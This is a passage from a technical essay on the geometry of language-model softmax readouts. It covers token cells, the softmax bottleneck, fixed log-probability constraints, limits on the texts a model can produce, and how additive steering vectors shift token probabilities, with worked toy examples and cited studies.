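Chang and McCallum expect such equalities because contexts that favour "queen" over "king" also tend to favour "woman" over "man", by a similar amount. In real models the equality is only approximate. If the two sides differ by a vector ε, the "king" and "woman" regions can share a wall, but the lower of their two logits can exceed the higher of the "queen" and "man" logits by at most ‖x‖‖ε‖/2. For example, if ‖x‖ = 20 and ‖ε‖ = 0.01, the lead is at most 0.1, so the less likely of "king" and "woman" is at most 11% more likely than the likelier of "queen" and "man".

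### Why nearly all cells may touch

Results on random points suggest that token cells in thousands of dimensions may each border many others, unlike countries on a flat map, most of which border only a few.

Suppose Llama's 128,256 unembedding vectors each had 4,096 random coordinates drawn from the standard normal distribution. The state x = w_i + w_j would then give tokens i and j logits of about 4,096 each, while the highest of the other logits would be around 400. This gap is so wide that i and j should be the top two tokens for every one of the 8.2 billion possible pairs, so every cell would share a wall with every other.

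Donoho and Tanner (2005), in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension*, prove a much stronger result. They take n points from a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions and ask for the largest k such that every k + 1 of the points span a face of the hull. With k = 0 every point is a corner, and with k = 1 an edge joins every pair. Hulls with this property for larger k are called neighbourly. When d is large, the largest k almost certainly exceeds approximately

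d / (2e log(n/d))

With Llama's numbers this comes to about 219. That figure is approximate because the formula holds only in the limit of large d, but k = 1 is enough for every pair of cells to share a wall. By the same argument as for pairs, any set of up to about 220 tokens could then rank together above the rest of the vocabulary.

If every pair of cells touched, every concept region would be in one piece. A region could still be non-convex, like the parent region in the three-token readout, where all the cells touch.

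Real unembedding vectors are not random, and training makes some exceptions to the theorem likely. Unequal spread alone doesn't remove walls, because stretching the whole space preserves edges, and the theorem covers Gaussian points under any such stretching. But equalities like the one between "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" do remove walls in any number of dimensions, as do duplicates and tight clusters like those in the Qwen2.5 models. The number of touching pairs in a given model must therefore be measured. The searches by Grivas and colleagues and by Pappalardo don't provide this number, because they tested single tokens, not pairs.

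Listing every group of touching cells is infeasible. When each cell consists of the points nearest to its site, this list is the Delaunay triangulation. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) note in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* that the triangulation of n sites in d dimensions can have on the order of n^⌈d/2⌉ pieces. For Llama's n and d, that number has more than ten thousand digits. Testing pairs is easier, but running a linear programme for each of the 8.2 billion pairs would still take far too long. A practical survey could sample pairs at random, try x = w_i + w_j first, and run the linear programme only where that fails.

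Ordinary text also gives evidence about which cells touch. If a model ranks i first and j second at some position, and j has a cell, then their cells must touch. But a run over 250,000 positions can confirm at most 250,000 touching pairs, and it can't prove that any two cells don't touch.

Two cells can share a wall that is very small and far from any state that a prompt produces. A steering vector that leaves a cell with a hundred thousand walls also has to cross the one that borders the target cell.

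### Boundaries set by probability

Under the other definition, a concept region consists of the states where the concept's tokens together hold more than a stated share τ of the probability. For a single token i this region is still convex. Dividing the softmax formula through by exp(ℓ_i) turns the condition p_i > τ into

Σ_{j≠i} exp(ℓ_j − ℓ_i) < (1 − τ)/τ

Every term on the left is the exponential of a linear function of x, so the sum is convex, and the states where it stays below a constant form a convex set. The boundary of this set is smooth, whereas a cell's boundary has corners. In the three-token readout, the region where "father" has more than 50% probability is shaped like its cell with the tip rounded off. Along the horizontal axis, the region starts at 0.48 instead of at the origin.

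For a set of tokens S, the condition is

log Σ_{i∈S} exp(ℓ_i) − log Σ_{j∉S} exp(ℓ_j) > log(τ/(1 − τ))

Each term on the left is a log-sum-exp function, a smoothed version of the maximum. For m tokens, it exceeds their highest logit by at most log m. Both terms are convex, but their difference can curve either way, so the boundary is generally curved and the region need not be convex.

In the three-token readout, "father" and "mother" together hold more than half the probability where

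x₂ < log(exp(x₁) + exp(−x₁))

The boundary is a curve with its lowest point at (0, 0.69), and further out it approaches the two straight sides of the "friend" cell. Just below that point, the two definitions give different results. At (0, 0.5), "friend" ranks first with 45%, but "father" and "mother" have 27% each, for a concept total of 55%.

Raising the threshold can split a concept's region. In the four-token readout without biases, the parent concept has exactly half the probability at the origin. At a threshold of 60%, its region is two pieces that begin 0.96 to the left and right of the origin. Normalisation does not cause this split.

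### When a concept boundary is flat

For concepts like gender, where words come in pairs, the boundary can be much simpler. Write f for the female word and m for the male word of a pair. As for any two tokens, the log-odds within the pair are

log(p_f / p_m) = (w_f − w_m)·x + b_f − b_m

If w_f − w_m is the same vector δ for every pair, and b_f − b_m is the same number β, all the pairs have the same log-odds, s = δ·x + β. Each female word's logit is then its partner's logit plus s. Adding up the exponentials gives

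P(all female words) / P(all male words) = exp(s)

The two log-sum-exp functions differ by s, so the boundary between the female and male words is the flat surface s = 0. The condition is also necessary for all pairs to have equal odds at every state, because two linear functions that agree everywhere have the same coefficients.

For example, suppose "father" stays at (1, 0) and "mother" at (−1, 0), and "friend" is replaced with "uncle" at (1, 1) and "aunt" at (−1, 1). In both pairs, the female word's vector minus the male word's is (−2, 0), so the log-odds of the female word over the male one are −2x₁. At the state (2, 1), each female word is about 55 times less likely than its partner. The cells of "mother" and "aunt" together fill the left half of the plane, which is a convex region with a straight edge. A linear probe with the right weights would match this concept region exactly.

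If we add "friend", a word outside the pairs, at (0, 2), it ranks first in a wedge at the top that cuts into both halves. The odds of female to male words are still exp(−2x₁), but a female word no longer ranks first for every state on the female side.

Equal differences also limit which words can be the top two. If "mother" minus "father" equals "aunt" minus "uncle", then "mother" plus "uncle" equals "aunt" plus "father", which is the same kind of equality as in the jester's sentence. "Mother" and "uncle" therefore can't be the top two, and neither can "aunt" and "father". Without biases, every two pairs with the same difference rule out two such combinations, so twenty pairs rule out 380. If a readout makes gender perfectly linear, steering can't make "mother" and "uncle" the two leading candidates for the same blank.

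### How close real states come to a wall

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) defines a state's margin as the top token's logit minus the runner-up's, so a small margin means the two tokens are nearly tied. It calls the set of states with a margin below some small ε the expressibility gap. In six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, run on Wikipedia text, the median margin ranged from 0.49 to 0.64. Between 40% and 51% of positions had a margin below 0.5, so the top token was less than 1.65 times as likely as the runner-up.

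Brett (2026), in *Geometric Properties of the Voronoi Tessellation in Latent Semantic Manifolds*, repeated the measurement in April 2026 on Qwen3.5-4B-Base, which has 248,320 tokens and 2,560 dimensions. Over 256,577 positions the median margin was 1.03, and 30% of positions were below 0.5. The model's accuracy rose steeply with the margin:

| Margin | Positions | Top token correct |
|---|---|---|
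| Below 0.5 | 77,000 | 21.6% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 49,000 | 31.5% |
| 1 to 2 | 56,000 | 46.6% |
| 2 to 5 | 53,000 | 78.1% |
| Above 5 | 21,000 | 99.3% |

At 30% of positions, a change of 0.5 in the difference between the top two logits is enough to replace the top token. A steering vector can easily shift the logits of words unrelated to the concept by this much by accident.

Some near-ties depend on rounding. Qwen computes its logits in bfloat16, a number format with about two to three significant digits, so all the margins took only 223 distinct values. Brett recomputed the readout from the stored final states in higher precision and got 238,399 distinct values.

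Within Mabrok's six models, the larger ones had somewhat wider margins, which fits both authors' conclusion that larger models stay further from the walls. Qwen's wider margin is harder to interpret, because Qwen also differs in its training data, vocabulary and architecture. Its 95th-percentile margin is 6.2, while none of the six older models exceeds 1.8. The margin also correlates much more strongly with the spread of the whole distribution in Qwen, with a rank correlation of −0.65 against −0.16 to −0.23 in the older models. Differences this large make it risky to compare the two sets of figures, and part of the gap may come from how each study computed its logits.

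Mabrok also proves, under smoothness assumptions, that the share of states in the gap grows in proportion to ε when ε is small, and the measurements in both studies closely match this result. But almost any smooth distribution of margins that doesn't thin out near zero would produce the same proportional growth, so the match is weak evidence for the geometric theory.

Wider margins also don't mean better predictions. Brett trained Qwen, including its readout, for 200 more steps with an added reward for wide margins. At the heaviest setting, the median margin rose to 1.93, but 39,108 correct predictions became wrong and only 16,719 wrong ones became right. Weaker rewards did better, with about 16,300 corrections and between 5,300 and 7,900 new errors. The number of corrections barely changed with the strength of the reward, so they may come from the ordinary next-token training in every run,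 which used the same text as the evaluation. Brett did not do a run without the reward to check this.

The distance from x to the boundary where i and j tie is the logit margin divided by the distance between their vectors, (ℓ_i − ℓ_j)/‖w_i − w_j‖. A token with a lower logit than the runner-up can therefore have the nearer boundary if its vector is further from w_i. Borgwardt (2013), writing about power diagrams as classifiers, uses "margin" for the distance to the boundary, which is more useful than the logit margin for working out how far a steering vector must push.

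Both studies of margins call the token cells Voronoi regions, which is strictly accurate only if all the unembedding vectors have the same length. Mabrok states this condition, then omits it from the definition. According to Brett, vector lengths in Qwen3.5-4B vary by less than 5%, so the name is a fair approximation for that model. The imprecise name doesn't affect the measured margins, because they are computed directly from the logits.

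Real final states may also occupy only a small part of the space. From about 1,800 states per layer, Mabrok estimates that the six models' final states lie near curved surfaces of 11 to 17 dimensions, inside spaces of 768 to 2,048 dimensions. The true figures are probably higher, because so few points can't reveal a very high dimension. Still, the argument that nearly all cells touch relies on the full number of dimensions, and ordinary prompts probably come near only a fraction of the walls. Steering can push a state off its surface and across walls that no ordinary prompt approaches.

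## Which output distributions can no intervention produce?

Some distributions over the vocabulary belong to no final state at all, which puts them out of reach of every intervention before the readout.

### Sums that stay fixed

Give each token i a coefficient c_i, which may be positive, negative or zero, such that

Σ c_i = 0  and  Σ c_i w_i = 0

Under softmax, log p_i = w_i·x + b_i − log Z, where Z is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Multiplying by the coefficients and adding up gives

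Σ c_i log p_i = (Σ c_i w_i)·x + Σ c_i b_i − (Σ c_i) log Z = Σ c_i b_i

The final state x no longer appears in this weighted sum of log-probabilities, so the sum has the same value for every prompt and every intervention. In a model without output biases, that value is zero.

The toy readout with "father", "mother", "friend" and "boss" has one such constraint. The vectors of "father" and "mother" add up to zero, and so do those of "friend" and "boss", so p(father)·p(mother) = p(friend)·p(boss) at every final state. Two tokens are enough for a constraint if their vectors are identical, like the duplicates in Qwen2.5-1.5B, because an intervention that raises the probability of one raises the other's by the same amount.

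The two conditions on the coefficients are d + 1 linear equations in V unknowns, where V is the vocabulary size. They have at least V − d − 1 independent solutions. Each solution gives one constraint, so Llama 3.1 8B has at least 128,256 − 4,096 − 1 = 124,159 constraints. In this model, the log-probabilities of 4,097 suitably chosen tokens determine x and log Z, and therefore the probabilities of all the other tokens.

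This pattern can be detected from a model's outputs alone. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, collected output distributions for many prompts and counted how many were linearly independent. In open models, the count stops growing at the model's dimension. The same test on OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, whose weights are secret, gave a dimension of about 4,096.

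The constraints apply only to interventions made before the readout. Some commercial interfaces let users add a number to the logits of chosen tokens, which changes the b_i and therefore the fixed sums. In Gemma models with soft-capping, the sums stay fixed for the scores before the cap but not for the final log-probabilities.

Steering can still have considerable freedom under 124,159 constraints because, unless the vectors have some special arrangement, each constraint involves at least d + 2 tokens, which is 4,098 for Llama. If the coefficients are of similar size, raising one token's log-probability by 10 can be balanced by shifting those of 2,000 very unlikely tokens by 0.005 each, which no reader would notice. A constraint on only four common words is much more restrictive, because a large change to one word's log-probability requires noticeable changes among the other three.

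### The parallelogram of "king" and "woman"

The equality king + woman = queen + man, which keeps "king" and "woman" from being the top two tokens, also limits their probabilities. If it holds exactly and there are no biases, the fixed sum gives

p(king)·p(woman) = p(queen)·p(man)

Two numbers with a given product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so "queen" and "man" together have at least 2√(p(king)·p(woman)). All four probabilities add up to at most one, which gives

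√p(king) + √p(woman) ≤ 1

"King" and "woman" therefore can't both exceed 25%. If "king" has 50%, "woman" has at most 8.6%, and if "king" has 70%, "woman" has at most 2.7%. Chang and McCallum sketch a good prediction for the sentence about the jester who bows to one of them as 50% for "king" and 40% for "woman", but an exact parallelogram rules out that distribution.

In real models, the two sides differ by a vector ε = king + woman − queen − man. The logarithm of p(king)·p(woman) / (p(queen)·p(man)) is then ε·x instead of zero, and if "king" and "woman" are equally likely, each has at most

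1 / (2 + 2 exp(−ε·x/2))

| ε·x | Most that "king" and "woman" can each have |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% |
| 0.2 | 26.2% |
| 1 | 31.1% |
| 2 | 36.6% |
| 4 | 44.0% |

In the earlier example, ‖ε‖ = 0.01 and ‖x‖ = 20, so ε·x is at most 0.2 and the limit hardly changes. If ‖ε‖ were 0.14, a final state of the same length could give the two words 40% each.

How tightly the four-word constraint limits a real model therefore depends mainly on how large ε·x gets in practice. The figure accompanying Chang and McCallum's example suggests that the constraint is loose in GPT-2. It gives "king" 70%, "queen" 15%, "woman" 5% and "man" 2%, so the product of the probabilities for "king" and "woman" is nearly 12 times the product for "queen" and "man", and ε·x is about 2.5. If those are measured values, the constraint would allow "king" and "woman" up to 39% each at that ε·x, and the readout doesn't force "queen"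 into second place.

Chang and McCallum give two reasons why a model may still fail when ε allows the target distribution. The model may not have learned to produce the right final state, and the state that suits these four words may give other words the wrong probabilities. The second reason also applies to steering, because the smaller ε is, the further the state must move along it to separate the two pairs, and that movement changes the logit of every token whose vector isn't perpendicular to ε.

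### From rank to particular words

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) introduced this idea in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* as a claim about whole languages. They represented a language as a table of true log-probabilities, with a row for every context and a column for every token. A model's own table has rank at most d + 1, meaning that at most d + 1 of its rows are linearly independent. If the true table has a higher rank, the model must get the next-token distribution wrong for at least one context, however powerful its earlier layers are. They called this limit the softmax bottleneck.

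Whether this limit matters depends on the rank of real language, which nobody can measure directly because the true probabilities are unknown. Yang and colleagues argued that the rank is high. For example, the word after "north" is likely to be "korea" in an article on international politics but not in a textbook on American domestic history. They thought such dependence on context was too subtle to come from combining a few hundred basic patterns, roughly the number of dimensions in language models of the time.

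"Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck" proposes a mixture of softmaxes, which computes several final states for the same position, turns each into a distribution and averages the distributions. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text, this lowered perplexity from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. Averaging the states before softmax doesn't remove the bottleneck, because the average is still a single final state.

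The same holds for steering, because adding five vectors at once still produces one final state, which obeys every constraint. But the constraints apply to each run, not to the average over runs. For example, a program that tosses a coin before each run, and steers towards "king" on heads and "woman" on tails, can make each word appear in nearly half the runs.

In *On the SoftMax Bottleneck of Recurrent Language Models*, Parthiban, Mao and Inkpen (2021) tested the supposedly strong link between the rank of the table and perplexity and did not find one. Chang and McCallum proposed another reason why mixtures help, based on distributions with several modes, where the likely words are far apart and unwanted words lie between them. As with the parallelogram, adding dimensions does not necessarily make such a distribution reachable.

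Chang and McCallum's argument applies to more than parallelograms. If a weighted average of one group of word vectors equals a weighted average of another group, the words in the first group can't all rank above those in the second. They extend this to weighted sums whose weights have different totals on the two sides, such as UMass = 0.2 University + 0.2 Massachusetts, but the extension holds only while the logits are positive. If "University" and "Massachusetts" both have a logit of −1, "UMass" has a logit of −0.4 and ranks above both. The sign of a logit has no meaning of its own, so only relations whose weights have the same total on both sides restrict the output at every state.

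To test their explanation, Chang and McCallum gave GPT-2 an output layer with several softmaxes that also takes hidden states from earlier layers and positions as input. Over all text, the gain was about 15% of the gap between GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium. It was about three times as large in ambiguous contexts, taken as the tenth where the softmaxes differed most. When the candidate words formed an analogy, such as Paris, Berlin, France and Germany, perplexity fell from 2.3 to 1.7. The extra hidden states help on their own, so the overall gain overstates how much the geometry hurts performance. But the larger gains in ambiguous contexts and among analogies are what we would expect if the geometric explanation is right.

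### Does the bottleneck matter at current sizes?

For most sets of likely tokens, a few thousand dimensions seem to be enough. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) proves that even a readout with random vectors can give the top m tokens accurate probabilities for rather large m. Its experiments with random and trained readouts support this.

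The post *neural networks learn bloom filters* outlines how such a proof can work. Given m tokens with target probabilities q_i, we look for a state that gives them the logits t + log q_i for some large number t. These are m linear equations in d unknowns, which normally have many solutions if m is below d, and we take the shortest. For random vectors, the logits of all other tokens then probably stay well below t, so their combined probability shrinks towards zero as t grows. A rough calculation with Llama's vocabulary and dimension suggests that this works for up to about 170 tokens.

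This result is compatible with the parallelogram. Random vectors contain no parallelograms, and a random set of tokens from a trained model is unlikely to contain two opposite corners of one. But people steer towards sets of related words, whose vectors are likely to have regular differences. Success with random sets therefore doesn't guarantee success with "mother" and "uncle".

The post's own experiment tests a small version of the same problem, using a one-layer network trained to spread probability evenly over any given set of tokens from a vocabulary much larger than the network's width. The network learned to give each token a code, which is a small set of active coordinates, and to rank first every token whose active coordinates were all included in the combined codes of the requested tokens. This nearly always worked, but occasionally the combined codes also included the full code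 of an unrequested token, which then got an equal share of the probability. The experiment shows that training can find such a solution, although nobody has shown that large language models use it.

*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, July 2026) examines whether rank limits trained models on real text. Izzo counted which tokens followed each of about 84,000 strings from the training data of the Pythia models. Izzo then fitted a table of logits to these counts using 2,560 dimensions, the width of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, but with no transformer to restrict the final states. The fit was far closer to the counts than any of the trained models, including one with 12 billion parameters, so rank was not the main obstacle for these strings.

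As Izzo notes, training involves about 300 billion predictions, and the fit might get worse with many more strings. The result also has a narrower meaning for steering, because Izzo fitted new unembedding vectors to the strings, whereas steering has to use the model's existing vectors.

Godey and Artzi found that the bottleneck hinders training. The error signal from all V logits must pass back through d dimensions, which removed 95–99% of its norm in five model families. They tested the effect with an artificial language in which every text repeats one symbol. A network with 576 dimensions can represent this language for any vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 131,072 symbols, however, the network did not learn to repeat the symbol reliably at any learning rate they tried, although each symbol occurred about 300 times.

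They also trained eight models with about 2 billion parameters each, identical except that the rank of the readout ranged from 32 to 4,096. The rank-4,096 model needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the rank-32 model reached after 11 billion. This comparison mixes the readout's effect on training with its effect on which distributions the model can produce, because a rank-32 readout rules out far more of them. In the artificial language, the failure can come only from training.

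The readout may allow a distribution that the model never produces without intervention. In that case, adding a vector can move the final state to one that the earlier layers never learned to produce.

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (October 2026) still described the bottleneck as partly impeding expressivity in practice, citing, among others, the paper by Basri and Jacobs, which argues nearly the opposite. Both descriptions can be right about different outputs. An intervention cannot produce arbitrary exact probabilities for the whole vocabulary, but the highest-ranked tokens are mostly unconstrained.

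### Orders that never occur

Grivas and colleagues show that a readout with two dimensions and no biases can produce only 12 of the 24 possible orders of four tokens. The order changes only when the state crosses a line where two tokens have equal logits. Four tokens form six pairs, so there are six such lines, all through the origin. They divide the plane into 12 sectors, each with its own order.

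Moving the four vectors changes which orders are possible but not how many, as long as no two tie lines coincide. In the square formed by "father", "mother", "friend" and "boss", some tie lines coincide, so only eight orders are possible, and the token opposite the top-ranked one always ranks last. Output biases shift the lines away from the origin and raise the usual count from 12 to 18, and a third dimension makes all 24 orders possible. A token is unargmaxable when no possible order puts it first.

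A model with a full vocabulary cannot produce nearly all of the possible token orders. The number of ways to order Llama's 128,256 tokens has about 599,000 digits. Counting regions in the same way shows that the number of orders its 4,096 dimensions can produce has fewer than 28,000 digits. Almost all the orders it cannot produce differ from ones it can far down the list, among tokens that the model would never write. They matter for steering only when someone needs a particular order among a few related words, as in the jester's sentence.

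### How many texts can a model write?

Even when a model can produce every single token, some long sequences of tokens may be impossible. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) counts the texts that a model can produce when it always takes the top token. The prompts can be any m vectors with d coordinates each, including ones that don't correspond to words, as long as every vector stays within a radius r.

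The argument depends on finite precision. Meyer and colleagues assume that the model treats two inputs alike if they fall in the same small cube with sides of length η. The number of prompts that it can tell apart is then at most

(1 + 2r/η)^(dm)

Each of these prompts leads to one text, so the number of reachable texts has the same limit. There are V^n sequences of n tokens, so some are unreachable once n exceeds m·d·log(1 + 2r/η)/log V. Beyond that length, the reachable share falls exponentially with n.

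If each coordinate carried 16 bits of information, a vector with 4,096 coordinates would carry 65,536 bits. Choosing a token from Llama's vocabulary takes about 17 bits, so a single prompt vector could in principle specify any sequence of up to about 3,860 tokens.

Actual models fall well short of such limits. Meyer and colleagues froze the weights of models with up to 3 billion parameters and searched for one to five prompt vectors that would make each model write a given text exactly. The success rate stayed high up to a certain text length, then dropped sharply. That length grew almost linearly with the number of vectors, and it was greater for excerpts from books than for random tokens.

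For the book excerpts, the basic formula predicted 8 to 20 times as many tokens per vector as the search achieved. Accounting for the shape of the region that real states occupy and the unequal sizes of token cells lowered the ratio to between 4.6 and 10.8. Part of the remaining gap may come from the search, which can fail to find a prompt that exists.

A second theorem covers prompts of any length, but it needs the stronger assumption that the model cannot distinguish two prompts, whatever their lengths, if their collections of vectors are close enough as distributions. Even then, the length at which some texts must become unreachable grows exponentially with d, so with thousands of dimensions it exceeds any text that a model could write. Meyer and colleagues support the theorem by training models to copy strings of up to 50 tokens and showing that copying fails abruptly on longer ones.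 The failure occurs at lengths far below the theorem's limit, and poor generalisation from short strings to long ones would explain it equally well.

A fixed sum restricts the distribution for one next token. It depends only on the last position's final state and would hold even with perfectly precise arithmetic. This count's limit on texts, by contrast, concerns the whole prompt and disappears as η goes to zero. A text can be unreachable even though each of its tokens can rank first, because a single prompt must make every token rank first at its position.

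A steering vector that stays the same throughout a text has the same limit as one prompt vector. For a given prompt, it can select at most (1 + 2r/η)^d texts, if its length is at most r and the model has the same precision at the layer where the vector is added. This is rarely a problem, since people who steer towards joy or refusal would accept any of a huge number of texts. An intervention that can change at every step has no such limit, because it can choose each token in turn, provided that the token has a cell and the intervention can move the final state into it.

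## What happens to the output as one vector is added with growing strength?

Additive steering can't choose each token in turn, because it adds the same vector v at every step. If v goes directly into the final state and no normalisation follows, each logit is a straight line in the steering strength α:

ℓ_i(α) = ℓ_i(0) + α s_i, with s_i = w_i·v

Here ℓ_i(0) is token i's logit before steering and s_i is its slope. Some practical methods work this way. For example, *SLOT* (2025) describes a method that adds a vector to the final state just before the readout.

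### Which tokens come first, and in what order

At each strength α, the top token is the one with the highest line. The highest parts of all the lines form the upper envelope, which is made of straight segments whose slope increases each time the top token changes. Once two lines have crossed, the one with the larger slope stays above the other. As α grows, the top tokens therefore appear in order of increasing slope, and no token returns to the top after losing it.

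A steeper token j overtakes token i at

α = (ℓ_i(0) − ℓ_j(0)) / (s_j − s_i)

To trace the envelope from α = 0, we compute the α at which each token with a steeper logit would overtake the current top token, then move to the nearest crossing. The token that takes over there becomes the new top token, and we repeat the step. Each step takes one pass through the vocabulary.

A token can be skipped as the strength grows, never becoming the most likely one. The four-token readout with A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (−1, −1) and D = (0.2, 0.2), where only D has a bias, equal to 1, can show this. With v = (1, 1), the logits have slopes of 1 for A and B, 0.4 for D and −2 for C.

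From the final state (−2, −2), the logits are −2 + α for A and B, 4 − 2α for C, and 0.2 + 0.4α for D. C ranks first up to α = 1.583, D ranks first from there to α = 3.667, and A and B tie for first after that. From (4, −4), D never ranks first. A starts three points ahead of D and rises faster, so D falls further behind as α increases. D doesn't rank first at negative strengths either, because C overtakes A at α = −1.333, where D is still 2.2 points below both.

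We can distinguish the two cases by plotting each token as a point, with its slope on the horizontal axis and its initial logit on the vertical axis. A token ranks first at some strength exactly when its point is a corner of the plot's upper hull. D's point is 1.0 above the segment joining C and A when starting from (−2, −2), but 2.2 below it when starting from (4, −4).

The hull of a two-dimensional plot of slopes and initial logits has few corners, even though nearly every unembedding vector can be a corner of the hull in thousands of dimensions. If Llama's slopes and initial logits were independent and normally distributed, only about 17 of the 128,256 tokens would be on the two-dimensional hull, according to a formula for random points in a plane. The top token would then change about four times as α grew from zero without limit. Real slopes and logits are not independent, so the true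 number will differ, but almost all tokens probably never become the top token along any one steering line.

### How the probabilities move

Putting the new logits into the softmax formula and dividing the numerator and the denominator by the old sum of exponentials gives

p_α(i) = p_0(i) exp(α s_i) / Σ_j p_0(j) exp(α s_j)

Steering multiplies each token's original probability by exp(α s_i) and rescales the results to sum to one. Statisticians call this exponential tilting. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) gives the general rule that tilting by a linear function moves a distribution to another member of the same family. For a readout layer, the family is the set of distributions the layer can produce from any final state.

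Differentiating the logarithm of p_α(i) shows when a token gains:

d/dα log p_α(i) = s_i − s̄(α), where s̄(α) = Σ_j p_α(j) s_j

The average slope s̄ weights each token by its current probability. A token's probability rises as long as its slope is above this average. The average keeps rising, at a rate equal to the variance of the slopes. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) derives the same relation for rewards. The average eventually passes the slope of every token except the steepest, and each token's probability falls once the average has passed its slope. The table follows the four tokens from the state (−2, −2).

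| Strength α | C | D | A and B, each | Average slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.3% | 2.2% | 0.2% | −1.93 |
| 1 | 74.3% | 18.3% | 3.7% | −1.34 |
| 2 | 17.5% | 47.5% | 17.5% | 0.19 |
| 3 | 1.4% | 42.1% | 28.2% | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 29.0% | 35.4% | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.0% | 11.0% | 44.5% | 0.93 |

D's probability peaks at 48.6%, more than twenty times its starting value, when α is 2.23 and the average slope reaches 0.4. It then declines over a long range of α while D still ranks first. Starting from (4, −4), the same vector only lowers D's probability from its initial 4.7%, because the average slope is already 0.92 before any steering.

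Unless all tokens have the same slope, the average slope keeps rising with strength, so no token's probability can stay constant over a range of strengths. A user who compares the output at only two strengths can miss a temporary rise, like that of "friend" in the first toy readout.

*Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* proves that, among all distributions whose average reward reaches a given level, the tilted one has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original. The paper is about diffusion models, which generate their output from noise, but the proof requires only that the reward be bounded. If the slope is the reward, steering therefore changes the output distribution as little as possible, by this measure, for a given rise in the average slope. But the average slope doesn't measure the concept itself, because it counts every token that aligns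 with v, whether or not the user wanted that token.

The factor p_0(i) is also why a constant vector can have very uneven effects. Suppose steering multiplies one token's odds by e⁵, or about 148. The token rises to 94% if it began at 10%, but only to 0.15% if it began at 0.001%.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, observed this unevenness in practice. They used reinforcement learning to train a single vector, added after the last layer, to make a model better at mathematics. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this vector closed more than half of the gap between the base model and a fully trained one. The unembedding vector closest to it in direction belonged to the token "To". Although they added the vector at every position, it mainly affected the first word of the answer. Putting "To" at the end of the prompt raised the base model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points,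 about three quarters of the vector's gain.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the favoured token was "Step". When the model always took the top token, adding "Step" to the prompt worked even better than adding the vector, probably because the vector kept shifting the logits at later positions, where this no longer helped. Both models apply the final normalisation after the vector is added, so the formulas hold only approximately.

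### The odds of a concept along the line

For any two tokens i and j, the log-odds log(p_i/p_j) change at the constant rate s_i − s_j as the strength grows. Each token's share of the pair's combined probability therefore follows an exact sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is steepest where the two tokens are equally likely.

*MetaSteer* (2026) repeats Raina and colleagues' derivation of this rule and uses it to explain a result about preference training, in which a model learns to prefer one answer to another. For a single pair of answers, the training signal always pushes the final state in the same direction, which is the difference between the two answers' output vectors.

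That difference is a natural choice of v, but adding it can also raise a third token above the target. In a readout with tokens A at (2, 0), B at (1, 0.6) and C at (0, 1), the difference for moving from C to B is v = (1, −0.4). The logits of A, B and C then have slopes of 2, 0.76 and −0.4. From the state (0, 2), B ranks first only for strengths between 0.69 and 0.97. From (−2, −2), A overtakes C before B does.

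Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues measured such a curve in Llama 3.1 8B (*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, 2025). They asked the model whether it would say certain statements, and counted how often its "Yes" or "No" matched a persona such as a psychopath or a narcissist. They steered with a difference-of-means vector and put up to 128 example answers in the prompt. The log-odds of a matching answer were close to linear in the steering strength, and the examples added a separate term. Their formula has four fitted numbers per persona, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the average behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit.

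The readout alone cannot produce this result. The matching answer was "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the other half. A vector added to the final state would shift the log-odds of "Yes" by the same amount for every statement, making the matching answer more likely for one half and less likely for the other. Bigelow and colleagues steered at earlier layers, so the later layers must have made the same vector raise the log-odds of "Yes" for some statements and lower them for others. The linear relation held only from −3 to 3 for three of the personas and from −1.5 to 1.5 for two others. Steering had no clear effect in phi-4-mini-instruct.

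For a concept with a set of tokens S, let P_S be their combined probability. Its log-odds are the difference of two log-sum-exp functions, and the derivative of each is an average slope:

d/dα log(P_S / (1 − P_S)) = (average slope inside S) − (average slope outside S)

Both averages weight tokens by their current probabilities, so they change with α. The curve is an exact sigmoid if the gap between the averages stays constant, as when all tokens in S share one slope and all others share another. If every slope inside S is higher than every slope outside, the gap varies but is always positive, so the concept's probability always rises.

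When the slopes overlap, the concept's probability can fall temporarily. In the readout with "father", "mother" and "friend", steering from (2, 1) along (−1, 0) gives slopes of −1 for "father", 1 for "mother" and 0 for "friend". The probability of the concept "parent" is 73% at strength 0, 42% at strength 2 and 73% again at strength 4, because the slope of "friend" lies between those of the two parent words.

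A version of Descartes' rule of signs limits how often this can happen. If all slopes differ and the tokens are listed in order of slope, the concept's probability can cross any given threshold at most as many times as the list switches between concept tokens and others. The list "father", "friend", "mother" switches twice, which allows one dip. If a concept has many tokens scattered through the list, the rule can allow more dips.

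### When one vector works from every start

Suppose the target token i has a higher slope than every other token. From any final state, it then ranks first once

α > max over j ≠ i of (ℓ_j(0) − ℓ_i(0)) / (s_i − s_j)

For "mother" and v = (−1, 0) in the three-token readout, this gives a strength of 3 from the state (2, 1) and 7 from (2, 5).

If α can't be negative, it is also necessary that the target have the largest slope. Suppose another token j, with a different unembedding vector, has a slope at least as large as the target's. Some final state gives j the higher logit, and adding the vector to that state keeps j's logit above the target's at every strength. So a vector can make the target the top token from every final state exactly when the target has the largest slope. For a concept, it is enough that one of its tokens has the largest slope.

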